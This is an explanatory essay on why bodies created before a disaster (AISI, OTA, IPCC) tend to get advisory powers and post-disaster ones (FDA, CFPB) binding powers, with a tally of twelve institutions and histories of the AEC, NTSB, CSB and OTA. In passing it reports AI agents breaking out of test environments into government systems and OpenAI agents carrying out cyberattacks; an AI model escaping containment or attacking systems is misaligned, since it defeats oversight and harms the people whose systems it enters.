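# Why institutions created before a disaster tend to get advisory rather than binding powers

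## What separates a body that advises from one that can compel

The public bodies that oversee risky products and technologies differ greatly in what they can make a company do. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government, tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, often before release. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI's testers have found dozens of vulnerabilities this way. When they find one, they can tell the developer and inform ministers, but they cannot order a repair or delay a release, and no law lets them demand a model for testing.

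The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has binding power over new medicines. Section 505(a) of the federal drug law bars anyone from shipping a new drug across state lines unless an approval for it is in effect (*P.L. 75–717*, 1938, Social Security Administration text). If FDA reviewers find the evidence of safety insufficient, the drug stays off the market until the company persuades them or wins in court.

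The difference between advisory and binding powers matters most when public experts and a company disagree. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observed that AISI "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when public and company safety assessments differ. In Britain, the developer's assessment of an AI model prevails, whereas the FDA's assessment of a medicine prevails over the company's, subject to appeal.

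AISI has advisory power, meaning it can study, test, publish or recommend, but no one is legally required to comply. The FDA has binding power, so it can impose legal duties such as disclosing information, getting a licence, stopping an activity or paying a fine.

A body's timing is separate from its powers. An anticipatory body is a public institution that a government creates to deal with a risk before that risk has caused a disaster. AISI is anticipatory, as are the Office of Technology Assessment, which once advised the US Congress, and the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science. A reactive body is one that a government creates, or gives its main powers, in response to a disaster or scandal. Federal officials policed drugs long before 1938, but the FDA counts as reactive because Congress gave it control over new drugs only that year, after a poisonous liquid medicine, Elixir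 Sulfanilamide, killed about a hundred people in 1937.

What counts as a disaster is partly a judgement. The British MPs note that AI agents have already broken out of test environments and into government systems, so a law Parliament passed now would be hard to call purely anticipatory.

### The ladder of powers

Most bodies have more power than a laboratory but less than a licensing authority. Their powers can be roughly ranked by how much a company risks when it refuses to cooperate.

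| Rung | Legal act that creates the power | What the body can do if a company refuses | Familiar example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | A minister's decision and a budget | Work from public material | A government laboratory testing consumer goods |
| Recommend | A minister's decision, or a statute giving the body a right to advise | Publish the advice and repeat it | Crash investigators urging a change in aircraft design |
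| Compel information | A statute imposing a duty to report, keep records or admit inspectors | Pursue the refusal as an offence | A tax office demanding accounts |
| Set rules | A statute delegating rule-making in a defined field | Fine the company or take it to court for a breach | Safety standards for cars |
| License | A statute forbidding an activity without permission | Withhold permission, which makes going ahead unlawful | Approval of new drugs |
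| Stop or punish | A statute defining offences, penalties and a procedure | Seek seizure, closure, fines or prosecution | An inspector closing a dirty restaurant |

A company breaks no law when it refuses a body that can only study or recommend. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, in The Indian Express, reports that AISI disclosed in September 2026 that Anthropic, a leading US developer, had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. AISI had no legal remedy. New York's new state testing programme starts from an even weaker position, because its researchers can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*.

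A recommendation can call for sweeping powers and still bind nobody. In November 2026 a panel of experts advised California's governor that state officials should be able to order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous AI system. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, a CalMatters article, describes the panel's report as a blueprint for legislation. State officials will not gain the shutdown power until legislators act on the report.

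Legally, a body goes from advising to compelling once it can require others to hand over information. *21 U.S.C. § 331. Prohibited acts*, reproduced by the UMKC School of Law, includes refusing to let officials see or copy certain records among the acts that US drug law prohibits. The refusal is an offence whatever the records would have shown. New York State's RAISE Act also requires disclosure. From January 2027, large AI developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A duty to disclose still leaves the developer to decide whether to release a model.

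Britain may soon move from advisory to binding powers over AI companies. In October 2026 the government tabled a clause that would give it broad discretion to inspect them and test their systems, the journalist Elle Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. The MPs' report, published in mid-November, still listed statutory access to models among the gaps in British law.

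Rules and licences both bind, but a rule leaves officials to find breaches after the fact, while a licence requires a company to get permission before it sells. The US car-safety agency crashes vehicles into walls, publishes the results and prescribes national standards, a process that the Associated Press sketches in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Manufacturers certify their own cars against those standards and sell them without prior approval. *Assuring the Safety of New Drugs*, by the physician Ralph G. Smith, explains that before 1938 a company could also sell a new drug without consulting any federal agency, and that the Food and Drugs Act of 1906 covered adulteration and false labelling only once the drug was in distribution. A new Act in 1938 brought officials in before the first sale.

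The strength of a licence depends on small details of drafting. A bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in November 2026 would require developers to submit certain AI models to the National Security Agency for a 30-day review, which officials could extend by another 30 days. MeriTalk reports in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing a model, which would make the review close to a licence. But they could also release the model if the government missed its deadline, so an agency with too few staff to finish on time would be unable to hold it back.

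Power to stop or punish a company usually comes with protections for it. Officials may withdraw an approved drug after giving the manufacturer notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and the manufacturer can then ask a court to review the order, according to a federal appeals court opinion on Leagle. Shipping a new drug without approval can also lead to criminal charges. In 1965, prosecutors in New York charged defendants with doing so in 1962, in a case before District Judge McLean.

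A body can have binding powers over some matters and only advisory powers over others. The US National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena records after a plane crash, but it can only recommend changes to airlines and manufacturers.

### Formal power and actual influence

The ladder ranks legal powers, which are an imperfect guide to what happens in practice. Companies often follow advice that they could lawfully ignore. A developer has its own reasons to fix a flaw that AISI's testers have shown it, since customers and criminals may find the same flaw later. In remarks published by Computer Weekly, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute's testers work with developers to find vulnerabilities and fix them before a system is widely used.

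Publishing its findings is the only sanction an advisory body can apply by itself when a company won't cooperate voluntarily. A bad result that journalists and customers can read may hurt a company more than a modest fine. The body gives up this sanction if it keeps its findings private. The Associated Press reports that the US counterpart of AISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recently renamed CAISSI, has stopped publishing its research.

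Funding conditions can also make advice binding in practice. The US National Institutes of Health publishes guidelines on research with recombinant DNA, and institutions that take its grants for such work must follow them or risk losing the money. Courts can give advice force too, because a judge or jury deciding whether a company took reasonable care may consider what a respected public body had recommended. A company that ignored a specific warning will struggle to argue that it didn't know about the risk. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over cyberattacks that its agents carried out, and in such a case an old test report could matter a good deal.

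Depending on goodwill for influence can make a body less candid, though. Rif Saurous, of the AI-testing nonprofit METR, told California senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the companies will keep working with them. METR is a private organisation, but a public institute that needs permission to test a developer's next model has the same reason to soften its report on the current one. Outsiders would find it difficult to tell how often this happens.

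Conversely, a body can have legal powers that it hardly uses. Mathew McCubbins, in *Abdication or Delegation?*, gives the example of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, whose procedures and budget greatly limited the power its statute appeared to give it. Congress made the commission responsible for proposing safety rules but originally required it to contract out the drafting, and one contract would have cost more than the commission had for the entire approval process. The drafting therefore fell to outside groups that could pay for it themselves.

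Some agencies decline power. The US Environmental Protection Agency insisted that it had no jurisdiction over greenhouse gases until the Supreme Court ruled otherwise in 2007, and the FDA maintained for many years that it had no authority over tobacco. In *Designing Agencies* (2011), Jacob Gersen suggests that such agencies may have been protecting their autonomy, since regulating a new field can make new enemies. An agency can also be too small to use binding power well. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If Congress gave it the power to license AI models, its staff would probably have to choose between delaying releases and approving them with little scrutiny.

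Formal power is a better test than influence for sorting institutions, because one can check whether a company may lawfully say no to the institution. Influence varies from year to year with budgets, personalities and companies' attitudes.

### Delegation, and why coercion normally needs a statute

A minister can set up a research institute with a decision and some money, because research doesn't restrict anyone's liberty. An official who orders a private company to stop selling something has to show a court the source of that authority, which in most democracies is a statute. McCubbins traces the underlying idea to social contract theory, in which a government can legitimately coerce people only with their consent, given through an elected legislature.

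Legislators cannot examine every drug or car, so they delegate some of their decision-making authority to agencies. In the US, for example, Congress required prior approval for new drugs and gave the decision to a cabinet secretary, who authorised the FDA's commissioner to act. Early followers of Thomas Jefferson wanted Congress to write statutes so specific that officials had almost nothing left to decide. American courts gradually abandoned that strict position, but agencies still needed some statute to authorise them, and most US agencies are, in Gersen's phrase, "creatures of statute".

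Governments sometimes find an older law broad enough to cover a new problem, though judges may disagree. The FDA reversed its earlier position and claimed authority over tobacco, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had never granted the agency that authority.

A US president would need authority from Congress to impose mandatory licensing on advanced AI models, which is why supporters of compulsory review have introduced a bill. Some of President Trump's officials had spoken publicly of an "FDA for AI" before he signed an executive order on advanced models in June 2026. The order sets up voluntary testing and includes a clause against reading it as authority for mandatory licensing, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* in Tech Policy Press.

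McCubbins treats the risk legislators take when they delegate as a principal-agent problem, in which one party relies on another to act for it. The legislature loses out when an agency can act without asking first, has different interests from the legislature, and cannot be effectively checked afterwards. In the United States the last condition is often met, because reversing an agency by statute takes both chambers of Congress and usually the president. An agency may therefore be safe if it keeps just one of the three satisfied. Expertise adds to the risk, since legislators chose the agency for knowledge they lack. An advisory body is much less risky because politicians can ignore its experts if they are wrong or merely inconvenient.

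One way to contain the risk is to give expertise and the power to compel to different bodies. Under the original design of US workplace-safety law, as McCubbins describes it, a research institute had to identify a hazard before a different agency could regulate it. The British MPs propose a similar division for AI. According to the Society for Computers & Law's summary, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, AISI would supply technical evidence, ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, and a new regulator could pause training or prohibit a release. An advisory body can therefore do its job within a binding system without issuing orders itself.

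The claim at issue is that anticipatory bodies tend to receive only the power to study and recommend, while reactive bodies more often receive power to license, order and punish. Several explanations could account for such a pattern, and they do not exclude one another:

- Politicians may want neutral experts, and fear that enforcement would draw those experts into political fights.
- Before a disaster, the companies that would pay for regulation have organised lobbies, while the people it would protect do not yet know who they are.
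- Legislators may hesitate to impose duties when nobody can say how large a risk is or which rule would reduce it.
- Governments in a hurry may create a body by executive decision, and so without the statute that coercion requires.
- Where a risk crosses borders, states may refuse to let a shared institution bind them.

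## How well the pattern holds across real institutions

To help check whether the pattern exists, the table lists twelve well-known bodies and shows what prompted each one and the highest rung it reached on the ladder of powers. Each date is when the body received those powers, so the FDA appears under 1938, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which Congress created in 1946, appears under 1954.

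| Body | Date | What prompted it | Timing | Highest rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) | 1972 | Congress wanted technical advice of its own | Anticipatory | Study |
| IPCC | 1988 | Scientists' warnings about global warming | Anticipatory | Study |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2023 | Rapid progress in AI models | Anticipatory | Recommend |
| US AI safety institute (later CAISI) | 2023 | A presidential order on AI | Anticipatory | Recommend |
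| UN scientific panel on AI | 2025 | A UN agreement on digital technology | Anticipatory | Study |
| AEC, civil reactor licensing | 1954 | Plans to let private firms build reactors | Anticipatory | Stop or punish |
| EU AI Office | 2024 | Preparation of the EU's AI Act | Anticipatory | Stop or punish |
| FDA, control of new drugs | 1938 | Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths | Reactive | Stop or punish |
| Federal Aviation Agency | 1958 | Airliner collision over the Grand Canyon | Reactive | Stop or punish |
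| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | 2010 | Financial crisis of 2007–09 | Reactive | Stop or punish |
| National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | 1967 | Merger of transport agencies, after decades of crashes | Reactive (doubtful) | Recommend, with subpoenas for investigations |
| Chemical Safety Board (CSB) | 1990 | Bhopal gas leak and US chemical accidents | Reactive | Recommend, with subpoenas for investigations |

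The bodies are mostly at either end of the range from advisory to binding powers. Every body that can issue licences or set general safety rules can also seek penalties, since a licence means little if nobody can act against a company that operates without one.

### The tally and how easily it moves

Five of the seven anticipatory bodies can only advise, compared with two of the five reactive ones. The difference is in the expected direction, but it could easily be luck. Of the 792 ways to choose which seven of the twelve bodies are advisory, 246 put five or more of them in the anticipatory group. If timing had nothing to do with powers, the probability of a split at least this lopsided would therefore be about 0.31 (a one-sided Fisher exact test).

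The two advisory bodies in the reactive group, the NTSB and the CSB, investigate accidents and work beside regulators that can turn their advice into rules. Without them, the count is five of seven against none of three, and the probability falls to about 0.08.

The list is hand-picked, so neither figure supports conclusions about public institutions in general. The figures show only how much the result depends on which bodies are included and how they are classified. A few other defensible decisions move the result further.

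| Coding | Anticipatory bodies that only advise | Reactive bodies that only advise | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the first table | 5 of 7 | 2 of 5 | 0.31 |
| Leave out the accident investigators | 5 of 7 | 0 of 3 | 0.08 |
| Treat the investigators' subpoenas as binding power | 5 of 7 | 0 of 5 | 0.03 |
| Treat atomic licensing as reactive | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0.12 |
| Add Britain's fertility regulator | 5 of 8 | 2 of 5 | 0.41 |
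| Add two US disaster commissions | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 0.50 |

The investigators' subpoena power is, strictly speaking, binding, but the first table classifies them as advisory because neither can make anyone change a valve or a cockpit. That classification alone raises the probability from 0.03, which many social scientists would accept as a finding, to 0.31, which they would not.

The test also wrongly assumes that the cases are independent. The British and American AI institutes both date from November 2023, and Congress modeled the CSB on the NTSB. Counting such pairs as separate evidence overstates the case for or against the pattern. The exceptions are more informative than the totals because their histories show why legislators departed from the pattern.

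### Atomic licensing came before a reactor disaster

In August 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and made it unlawful for them to own or operate a reactor without a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission. The United States had no commercial nuclear plants at the time, and its first full-scale civilian plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, began producing power only in 1957. On the face of it, Congress granted this binding power wholly in advance of any disaster.

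When Congress acted in 1954, it already had reason to fear atomic energy, even without a reactor accident. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 had killed more than 100,000 people, and in March 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Whether the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) counts as anticipatory therefore depends on how one describes the risk. Congress acted before a disaster if the risk is a power plant accident, but after the bombings if it is atomic energy as a whole.

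Licensing also loosened the government's control. Under the 1946 law that created the AEC, the federal government owned the country's fissionable material and the facilities that produced it, and private firms could not own reactors. Electricity companies and equipment makers gained from the 1954 law because it let them into the business, and no established private reactor industry stood to lose from it. The government kept owning the fuel until the 1960s, so a company that defied the AEC would have had none for its reactor.

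AI developers are in a different position because they already build and sell models without a general licence. A licensing law would take away a freedom they use. The AEC shows that a legislature can create a strong regulator before an industry has caused a disaster, but the state already controlled the whole field when the AEC was created. That makes it a weak precedent for imposing licences on companies that are already operating.

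Having the power early did not make the AEC cautious, either. Congress had told it to promote nuclear power as well as license it. In 1956 the AEC's own committee of reactor safety experts advised that too little was known to be confident that Fermi 1, an experimental type of reactor planned for a site near Detroit, could run there without danger to the public. The commissioners issued a construction permit anyway and left the remaining safety questions for the later decision on an operating licence. The Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961. In October 1966 part of the reactor's fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

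Congress had meanwhile tightened the procedure. In 1957 it made the expert committee a statutory body and required the AEC to publish the committee's reports on proposed reactors. In 1974 it abolished the AEC and moved licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had no duty to promote the industry.

### Accident investigators followed disasters but cannot give orders

The NTSB is a doubtful member of the reactive group. The case for including it starts in 1956, when two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. *NTSB Marks 50th Anniversary* (2017), from the aviation news outlet AIN, links the collision to the Federal Aviation Act of 1958 and describes the Act as a framework that later became part of the modern NTSB. But accident investigation initially stayed with an older agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight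 Commission.

The NTSB came out of a reorganisation. According to the Senate Government Operations Committee's *Establishing a Department of Transportation* (1966), some 35 federal agencies had transport responsibilities. The bill would transfer existing agencies' safety duties to a new department and the new board. President Lyndon Johnson said the board would investigate the causes of accidents, check compliance with safety standards and examine whether the standards were good enough. In the same remarks he deplored the deaths of 50,000 Americans a year on the roads, but he was arguing for a separate highway safety bill. No single disaster explains the NTSB, so there is a good case for moving it out of the reactive group.

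The NTSB's lack of regulatory power was deliberate. The Department of Transportation, which originally housed the board, ran and regulated parts of the transport system, so an investigation might well find that the department's own rules had failed. Congress separated the board from the department completely in 1974. The board's own *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* quotes the reasoning that no agency could investigate properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from every other.

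Recipients usually do what the NTSB recommends. By 2024 it had closed more than 12,700 recommendations, and recipients had carried out 82% of them. The rate has barely changed in decades. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives figures between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008, though these are probably running totals because they vary so little. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page reports that in 2025 the board issued 131 recommendations, closed 67 as acceptable and closed nine as unacceptable.

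The NTSB's 82% acceptance rate is impressive for a body that cannot impose fines, but it overstates how quickly things change. It excludes open recommendations, and the board usually takes several years to close one. The board also decides whether a response is acceptable, and the rate doesn't measure whether its recommendations went far enough.

In September 2022, for example, a de Havilland Otter seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay in Washington State, killing all ten people aboard. The NTSB found that a lock ring was missing from the system that adjusts the aircraft's horizontal tail. Without the ring, a part unscrewed in flight and the pilot could no longer control the plane's pitch. The board sent recommendations to the US and Canadian aviation authorities and to the manufacturer. De Havilland Canada rewrote its maintenance manual to require a new ring after every repair of that part, and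 it warned operators about unapproved seals that could make the part harder to assemble correctly. The NTSB closed these three recommendations in April 2026, more than three and a half years after the crash.

De Havilland Canada had no legal duty to obey the NTSB, but it knew that two regulators with power over its aircraft had received advice about the same crash. The high acceptance rate may be largely due to those regulators. If so, an advisory body with no regulator working alongside it should expect a lower rate.

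The CSB was more plainly a response to disaster. In 1984 gas escaping from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and a series of chemical accidents followed in the United States between 1987 and 1989. Congress created the board in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. It investigates serious chemical accidents and makes recommendations to companies, unions, standards bodies and regulators, but it cannot issue citations or fines.

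The CSB does have some binding powers. Under its statute, reproduced in *Legislative Authority*, it can subpoena witnesses and documents, enter a site after a serious accident, and issue binding rules on reporting chemical releases. It did not issue its reporting rule until 2020, after a federal judge had ordered it to. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the labour secretary, who oversees the workplace-safety agency OSHA, must reply in writing within 180 days to any recommendation the CSB sends them and give reasons for anything they decline to do.

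Senators wanted to keep the investigators apart from the rule-makers. The U.S. Senate's *Clean Air Act Amendments Legislative History* argues that an agency that does both jobs is unlikely to admit quickly that its own rules were too weak to prevent an accident, and that its investigators tend to look for violations of existing rules and neglect causes that no rule prohibited. The senators also doubted that the EPA would use its new authority over chemical accidents if it had the choice. They considered writing deadlines and lists of equipment into the law, but decided that so much detail might do harm at that stage and created an independent board to prod the EPA instead.

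Congress even barred litigants from using the CSB's findings in lawsuits for damages. According to the U.S. Senate report, companies would cooperate less if their answers could be used in such lawsuits. Congress therefore gave up one way that advice can gain legal force so that the CSB could get better evidence.

The same law gave binding powers to the EPA. It required the agency to issue accident-prevention rules within three years and made it illegal to run a plant in breach of them. Congress therefore responded to Bhopal by both creating an adviser, the CSB, and strengthening a regulator. The first table counts organisations, so it includes the CSB but misses the EPA's new powers. If it counted laws, the 1990 Act would be firmly among the binding responses to disaster.

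The CSB's record is weaker than the NTSB's and harder to interpret. Congress did not fund it for years, and it began work only in January 1998. SEJ, an association of environmental journalists, describes some good years after that, then serious management trouble that ended with the chairman's resignation in 2015. By September 2025 the board had sent investigators to more than 180 accidents and issued 1,025 recommendations, with 42 staff and $14.4 million a year, according to the CSB's *Performance and Accountability Report* (2026). An undated counter on the CSB's *RSS Feeds* page shows a slightly later total of 1,054, of which the board had closed 927, or 88%.

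That 88% is not comparable with the NTSB's 82%, because a closed recommendation is one that the CSB has stopped pursuing, whether or not the recipient followed it. Even when a recipient responds well, the change may not last. In 2007, the EPA's inspector general urged the board to track whether recipients kept following recommendations after it had closed them, according to a document from a 2013 CSB public meeting.

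Some important recommendations went unadopted for years. In July 2001 a tank of sulphuric acid exploded at a refinery in Delaware City and killed a worker. The CSB asked OSHA to extend its process-safety standard to certain storage tanks connected to equipment already covered by it. ISHN's *CSB chemical safety facility improvement is in slow mo* reports the board's complaint that OSHA had still not done so more than ten years later.

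The board also cannot stop a regulator from weakening safety rules. In 2024 the EPA adopted stronger accident-prevention rules, which included outside audits and a review of safer technologies, but it later proposed to amend them. CSB (2026) welcomed the 2024 rules in a comment letter on that proposal. SEJ's *Federal Chemical Safety Board Sends Warning on Trump Disaster Policy* reports that the board's two remaining members called the proposal "a significant step backwards".

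A small board is also easy to weaken without changing the law. EPA OIG (2026), the inspector general's office that audits the CSB, found that only two of the board's five seats were filled in November 2025. AIHA (2026) notes in its summary of the audit that if one of the two members left, the other could not approve investigation reports or safety recommendations. The White House has proposed giving the board no money in fiscal year 2027, according to Safety+Health's *Inspector general says vacant seats may hinder Chemical Safety Board’s effectiveness* (2026).

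The chemical industry has defended the CSB. Jonathan Katz, in *Chemical Industry Pushes Back on Trump Plan to Axe Safety Watchdog*, quotes the American Chemistry Council, a trade association, calling the board's reports and recommendations "a valuable resource". This support is not surprising, since the CSB gives companies expert explanations of accidents and does not fine them. It also fits the political scientist Terry Moe's argument that interest groups try to shape agencies to suit themselves.

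### Fame and dating distort the list

Regulators are easier to remember than commissions that investigate a disaster, publish a report and close, partly because regulators last and keep giving orders. President Reagan appointed one such commission after the Challenger space shuttle broke up in 1986, and President Obama appointed another after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. Both could only make recommendations, and adding just these two to the reactive group raises the probability in the tally to 0.50. One could add dozens more, since public inquiries are among the most common bodies that governments set up after disasters.

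One could reasonably object that temporary commissions and permanent agencies are too different to count together. But leaving out the commissions would limit the claim to permanent bodies and exclude from the evidence any government that responds to a disaster only with an inquiry.

Permanent bodies disappear as well. Gersen points out that agencies are often terminated or restructured, contrary to the common belief that they last forever. Congress created OTA to get early indications of a technology's likely effects, but the office lost its funding in 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. It remains famous because its admirers have campaigned to bring it back. Less celebrated advisory offices have probably been forgotten, whether they were created before a disaster or after one.

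Regulators that were created before any disaster and never faced one are also easy to overlook. In 1990 the British Parliament made it a crime to create human embryos outside the body without a licence, and set up the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority to issue the licences. People had argued fiercely about the morality of test-tube babies since the first was born in 1978, but there had been no disaster. The authority rarely appears in discussions of disasters and regulation, perhaps because it isn't associated with one.

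The pattern also depends on how "before" is defined. Federal officials had been licensing pilots and certifying aircraft since the 1920s, so the Federal Aviation Agency took over powers that already existed when the two airliners collided. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau likewise took over powers that several other agencies had held before the financial crisis. Dating each power from its first appearance in law would change the table. The classification of the AI bodies could also change, because in ten years a coder may count the recent break-ins by AI agents as a disaster and reclassify any body created after them.

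A sounder test would start from a complete list of agencies and record what prompted each one and its strongest power, ideally using coders who don't know the hypothesis. The political scientist David Lewis did part of this work when he compiled data on US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, which he used to study how far presidents could control them and how long they survived. Someone would still have to establish what prompted each agency's creation and decide which causes count as disasters.

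Until then, the histories of particular laws are better evidence than the tally, because they show how legislators treated similar proposals before and after a disaster. A bill to replace the weak 1906 drug law had been before Congress since 1933. It passed in 1938, after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, with a new section on the review of drugs before sale. The law professor Elizabeth Warren proposed a federal safety regulator for financial products in 2007, and Congress created one three years later, after the crash. In both cases, reformers had argued for stronger powers before the disaster, but legislators agreed only afterwards.

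## Why experts were denied power: the Office of Technology Assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) advised the US Congress for two decades but had no authority over any company. Its designers intended this, and their reasons are unusually well documented. Some feared that power would spoil the experts' judgement. Others, mostly members of Congress, did not want experts to share authority that belonged to elected politicians.

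The idea came from a House subcommittee on science chaired by Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat. Daddario worried about the side effects of new technology, particularly on the environment, and in 1966 his subcommittee proposed an "early warning" system for Congress. It called the work technology assessment, the study of a technology's likely effects, good and bad, including indirect ones. Daddario then asked several organisations how to do it, including the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that Congress chartered in 1863 to advise the government. The Academy reported in July 1969.

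### The Academy's case for an assessor without power

The Academy's panel rejected proposals, popular at the time, for an environmental agency that could forbid any technology it judged too harmful. The panel wanted an assessor "empowered to study and to recommend but not to act", with no authority to approve new technologies. It gave its reasons in the National Academies' *Approaches and Recommendations*, the chapter of the report that proposes new institutions.

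The panel's main reason for denying the assessors power was to keep them neutral. It thought that existing agencies had damaged their credibility by evaluating technologies they were also supposed to promote. The Federal Aviation Agency, for example, was responsible for developing a supersonic airliner. The panel applied the same argument to agencies with a duty to protect the public, such as the FDA. An assessor with that kind of duty, or with a veto, would no longer be a body "with no ax to grind". The panel also expected political pressure to lead to the "prompt corruption and ultimate collapse" of an agency that could veto any new technology.

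The evidence for separating evaluation from promotion is stronger than the evidence for separating evaluation from regulation. After the Atomic Energy Commission's handling of the Fermi 1 reactor, Congress eventually separated licensing from promotion, but it let the people who evaluated reactors keep the power to license them. The Academy's chapter gives no example of a regulator whose technical judgement got worse because it had the power to refuse approval.

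The panel also thought an assessor would need industry's help, because the companies developing a new technology hold much of the knowledge about it. It doubted that they would cooperate with an assessor who treated them like suspects. It did not object to government setting broad standards, such as those for car exhaust, so long as company engineers could work out how to meet them.

Choosing between technologies means choosing between people's interests and values, and the panel's remaining argument was that in a democracy such choices belong to elected politicians and to regulators with narrow, publicly defined responsibilities. The panel objected to a single office with authority over all technology, so the argument has much less force against a licensing body for one kind of product, such as medicines.

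The National Academies panel admitted it faced "something of a paradox", because it wanted the assessor to be both influential and neutral. It hoped that working closely with people in power would make up for the assessor's own lack of power. One unit would work for the president and another for Congress, and the congressional unit might be able to obtain information from any government agency, "by subpoena if necessary". The panel also considered a fully independent board, but thought it would be too far from the politicians who made decisions.

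The panel also saw a danger in relying on Congress. Offices that served the whole of Congress had tended to be short of staff and to work on whatever legislators asked for, so they lost control of their priorities. The panel considered setting priorities one of an assessor's most essential functions. Its members could not agree on whether the president's unit or the congressional one should carry more weight. They insisted on having both, but Congress created only the congressional unit.

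### How Congress kept control

The idea came from Daddario's concern about side effects, but that concern probably doesn't explain why the idea became law. The historian Gregory Kunkle (1995) argues in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* that the most important factor was Congress's desire for technical advice independent of the president. The president had science advisers and expert agencies, while members of Congress had to judge expensive programmes on testimony from the scientists who had conceived them and would spend the money.

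Daddario introduced a bill in April 1970, and some witnesses and industrialists took it for regulation in disguise. Larry Ruff, an economist at the University of California at San Diego, told the subcommittee that societies were too complex for any committee to work out a technology's indirect effects, even in hindsight. He thought charging polluters a fee would do more good. Other critics called technology assessment "technology arrestment".

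Daddario replied that rules and regulation were "exactly what we do not intend to do". He and his colleagues began to talk less about managing technology and more about supplying Congress with information. The bill had never contained a power to license or forbid technologies, and they would have found it hard to add one later after they had promised so firmly that assessment was not regulation.

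When the House debated the bill in February 1972, members were more worried about their own authority than about industry's. Delbert Latta, an Ohio Republican, objected that the committee's report described the office's governing board as a "policymaking body". John Davis, the Georgia Democrat who had taken over the bill after Daddario left the House, agreed at once that the phrase was unfortunate. The Academy had wanted an assessor that could make recommendations, but Marvin Esch, a Republican supporter of the bill, assured members that the office's functions were "not functions of control, or even recommendation".

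Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, then challenged the makeup of the board itself. *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* (Hahn and Chalk, 1972) describes the bill's board as having eleven members: four from Congress, four members of the public appointed by the president, the heads of two congressional agencies, and the office's director. Brooks counted the agency heads and the director as the president's people too, which by his count gave the president a seven-to-four majority. His amendment replaced the whole board with ten members of Congress. It also stopped the director from starting studies on his own initiative.

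The House adopted the amendment by 29 votes to 19 and passed the bill by 256 to 118. Democrats voted 180 to 39 in favour, while Republicans split almost evenly, 76 to 79. Kunkle infers from the debate that the bill would have failed if its sponsors had not presented it as a way for Congress to hold its own against the president.

The public's share of seats on the board had been shrinking for years before Brooks removed its representatives. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Public Participation and Technology Assessment*, a survey of the legislative history, shows that Daddario's original bill of 1967 gave them all five seats. The first bill of 1970 gave them seven of thirteen, and the version that reached the House floor gave them four of eleven. The final law gave them none, though it added an outside advisory council.

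The Senate undid part of Brooks's work. It gave the two parties equal numbers of seats on the board, made the director a non-voting member, and restored his power to start studies, though only "in consultation with the Board". President Nixon signed the law in October 1972.

The bill that reached the House floor gave the office a subpoena power, as the Academy had suggested. Brooks objected, and the House kept the power for the board alone. Under the U.S. Congress's *Technology Assessment Act of 1972*, the board could demand witnesses and documents by majority vote. This power was broader than the one the Academy had suggested, which covered only government agencies. But the board had six voting members from each party, so a subpoena needed at least one vote from the other side, and its legislators could already seek subpoenas through their ordinary committees. The experts could not issue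 subpoenas. Executive agencies had a legal duty to supply information the experts requested, but companies did not.

Because Congress controlled the office, the Constitution also prevented it from having stronger powers. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled in *Buckley v. Valeo* that people appointed by congressional leaders cannot enforce federal law. The office's director answered to twelve legislators, so the office could not have issued licences or fines unless Congress had first given up control of it.

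The belief that power corrupts expert judgement helps explain why nobody designed OTA to approve or forbid technologies. Legislators' jealousy explains why the office could not freely choose what to study, although the Academy had wanted it to. Such jealousy does not depend on whether a disaster has happened, but a disaster may weaken it if voters start to blame legislators for failing to act.

### Topics chosen by committees

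OTA began serious work in early 1974, with Daddario as its first director. At the first joint meeting of the board and the advisory council, some council members began discussing ways to improve environmental policy. Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican who had helped write the law, interrupted them. He said Congress "would immediately rebel" at any sign that the office was making policy. The staff asked congressional committees for topics instead.

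The choice of the first study showed how little the council mattered. Senator Edward Kennedy, who chaired the board, wanted OTA to examine a generic drug dispute that was troubling his health subcommittee. The plan had been to consult the council first, but it would not meet for another month, and the board went ahead without it. Harold Brown, then president of the California Institute of Technology, resigned as the council's chairman in 1975.

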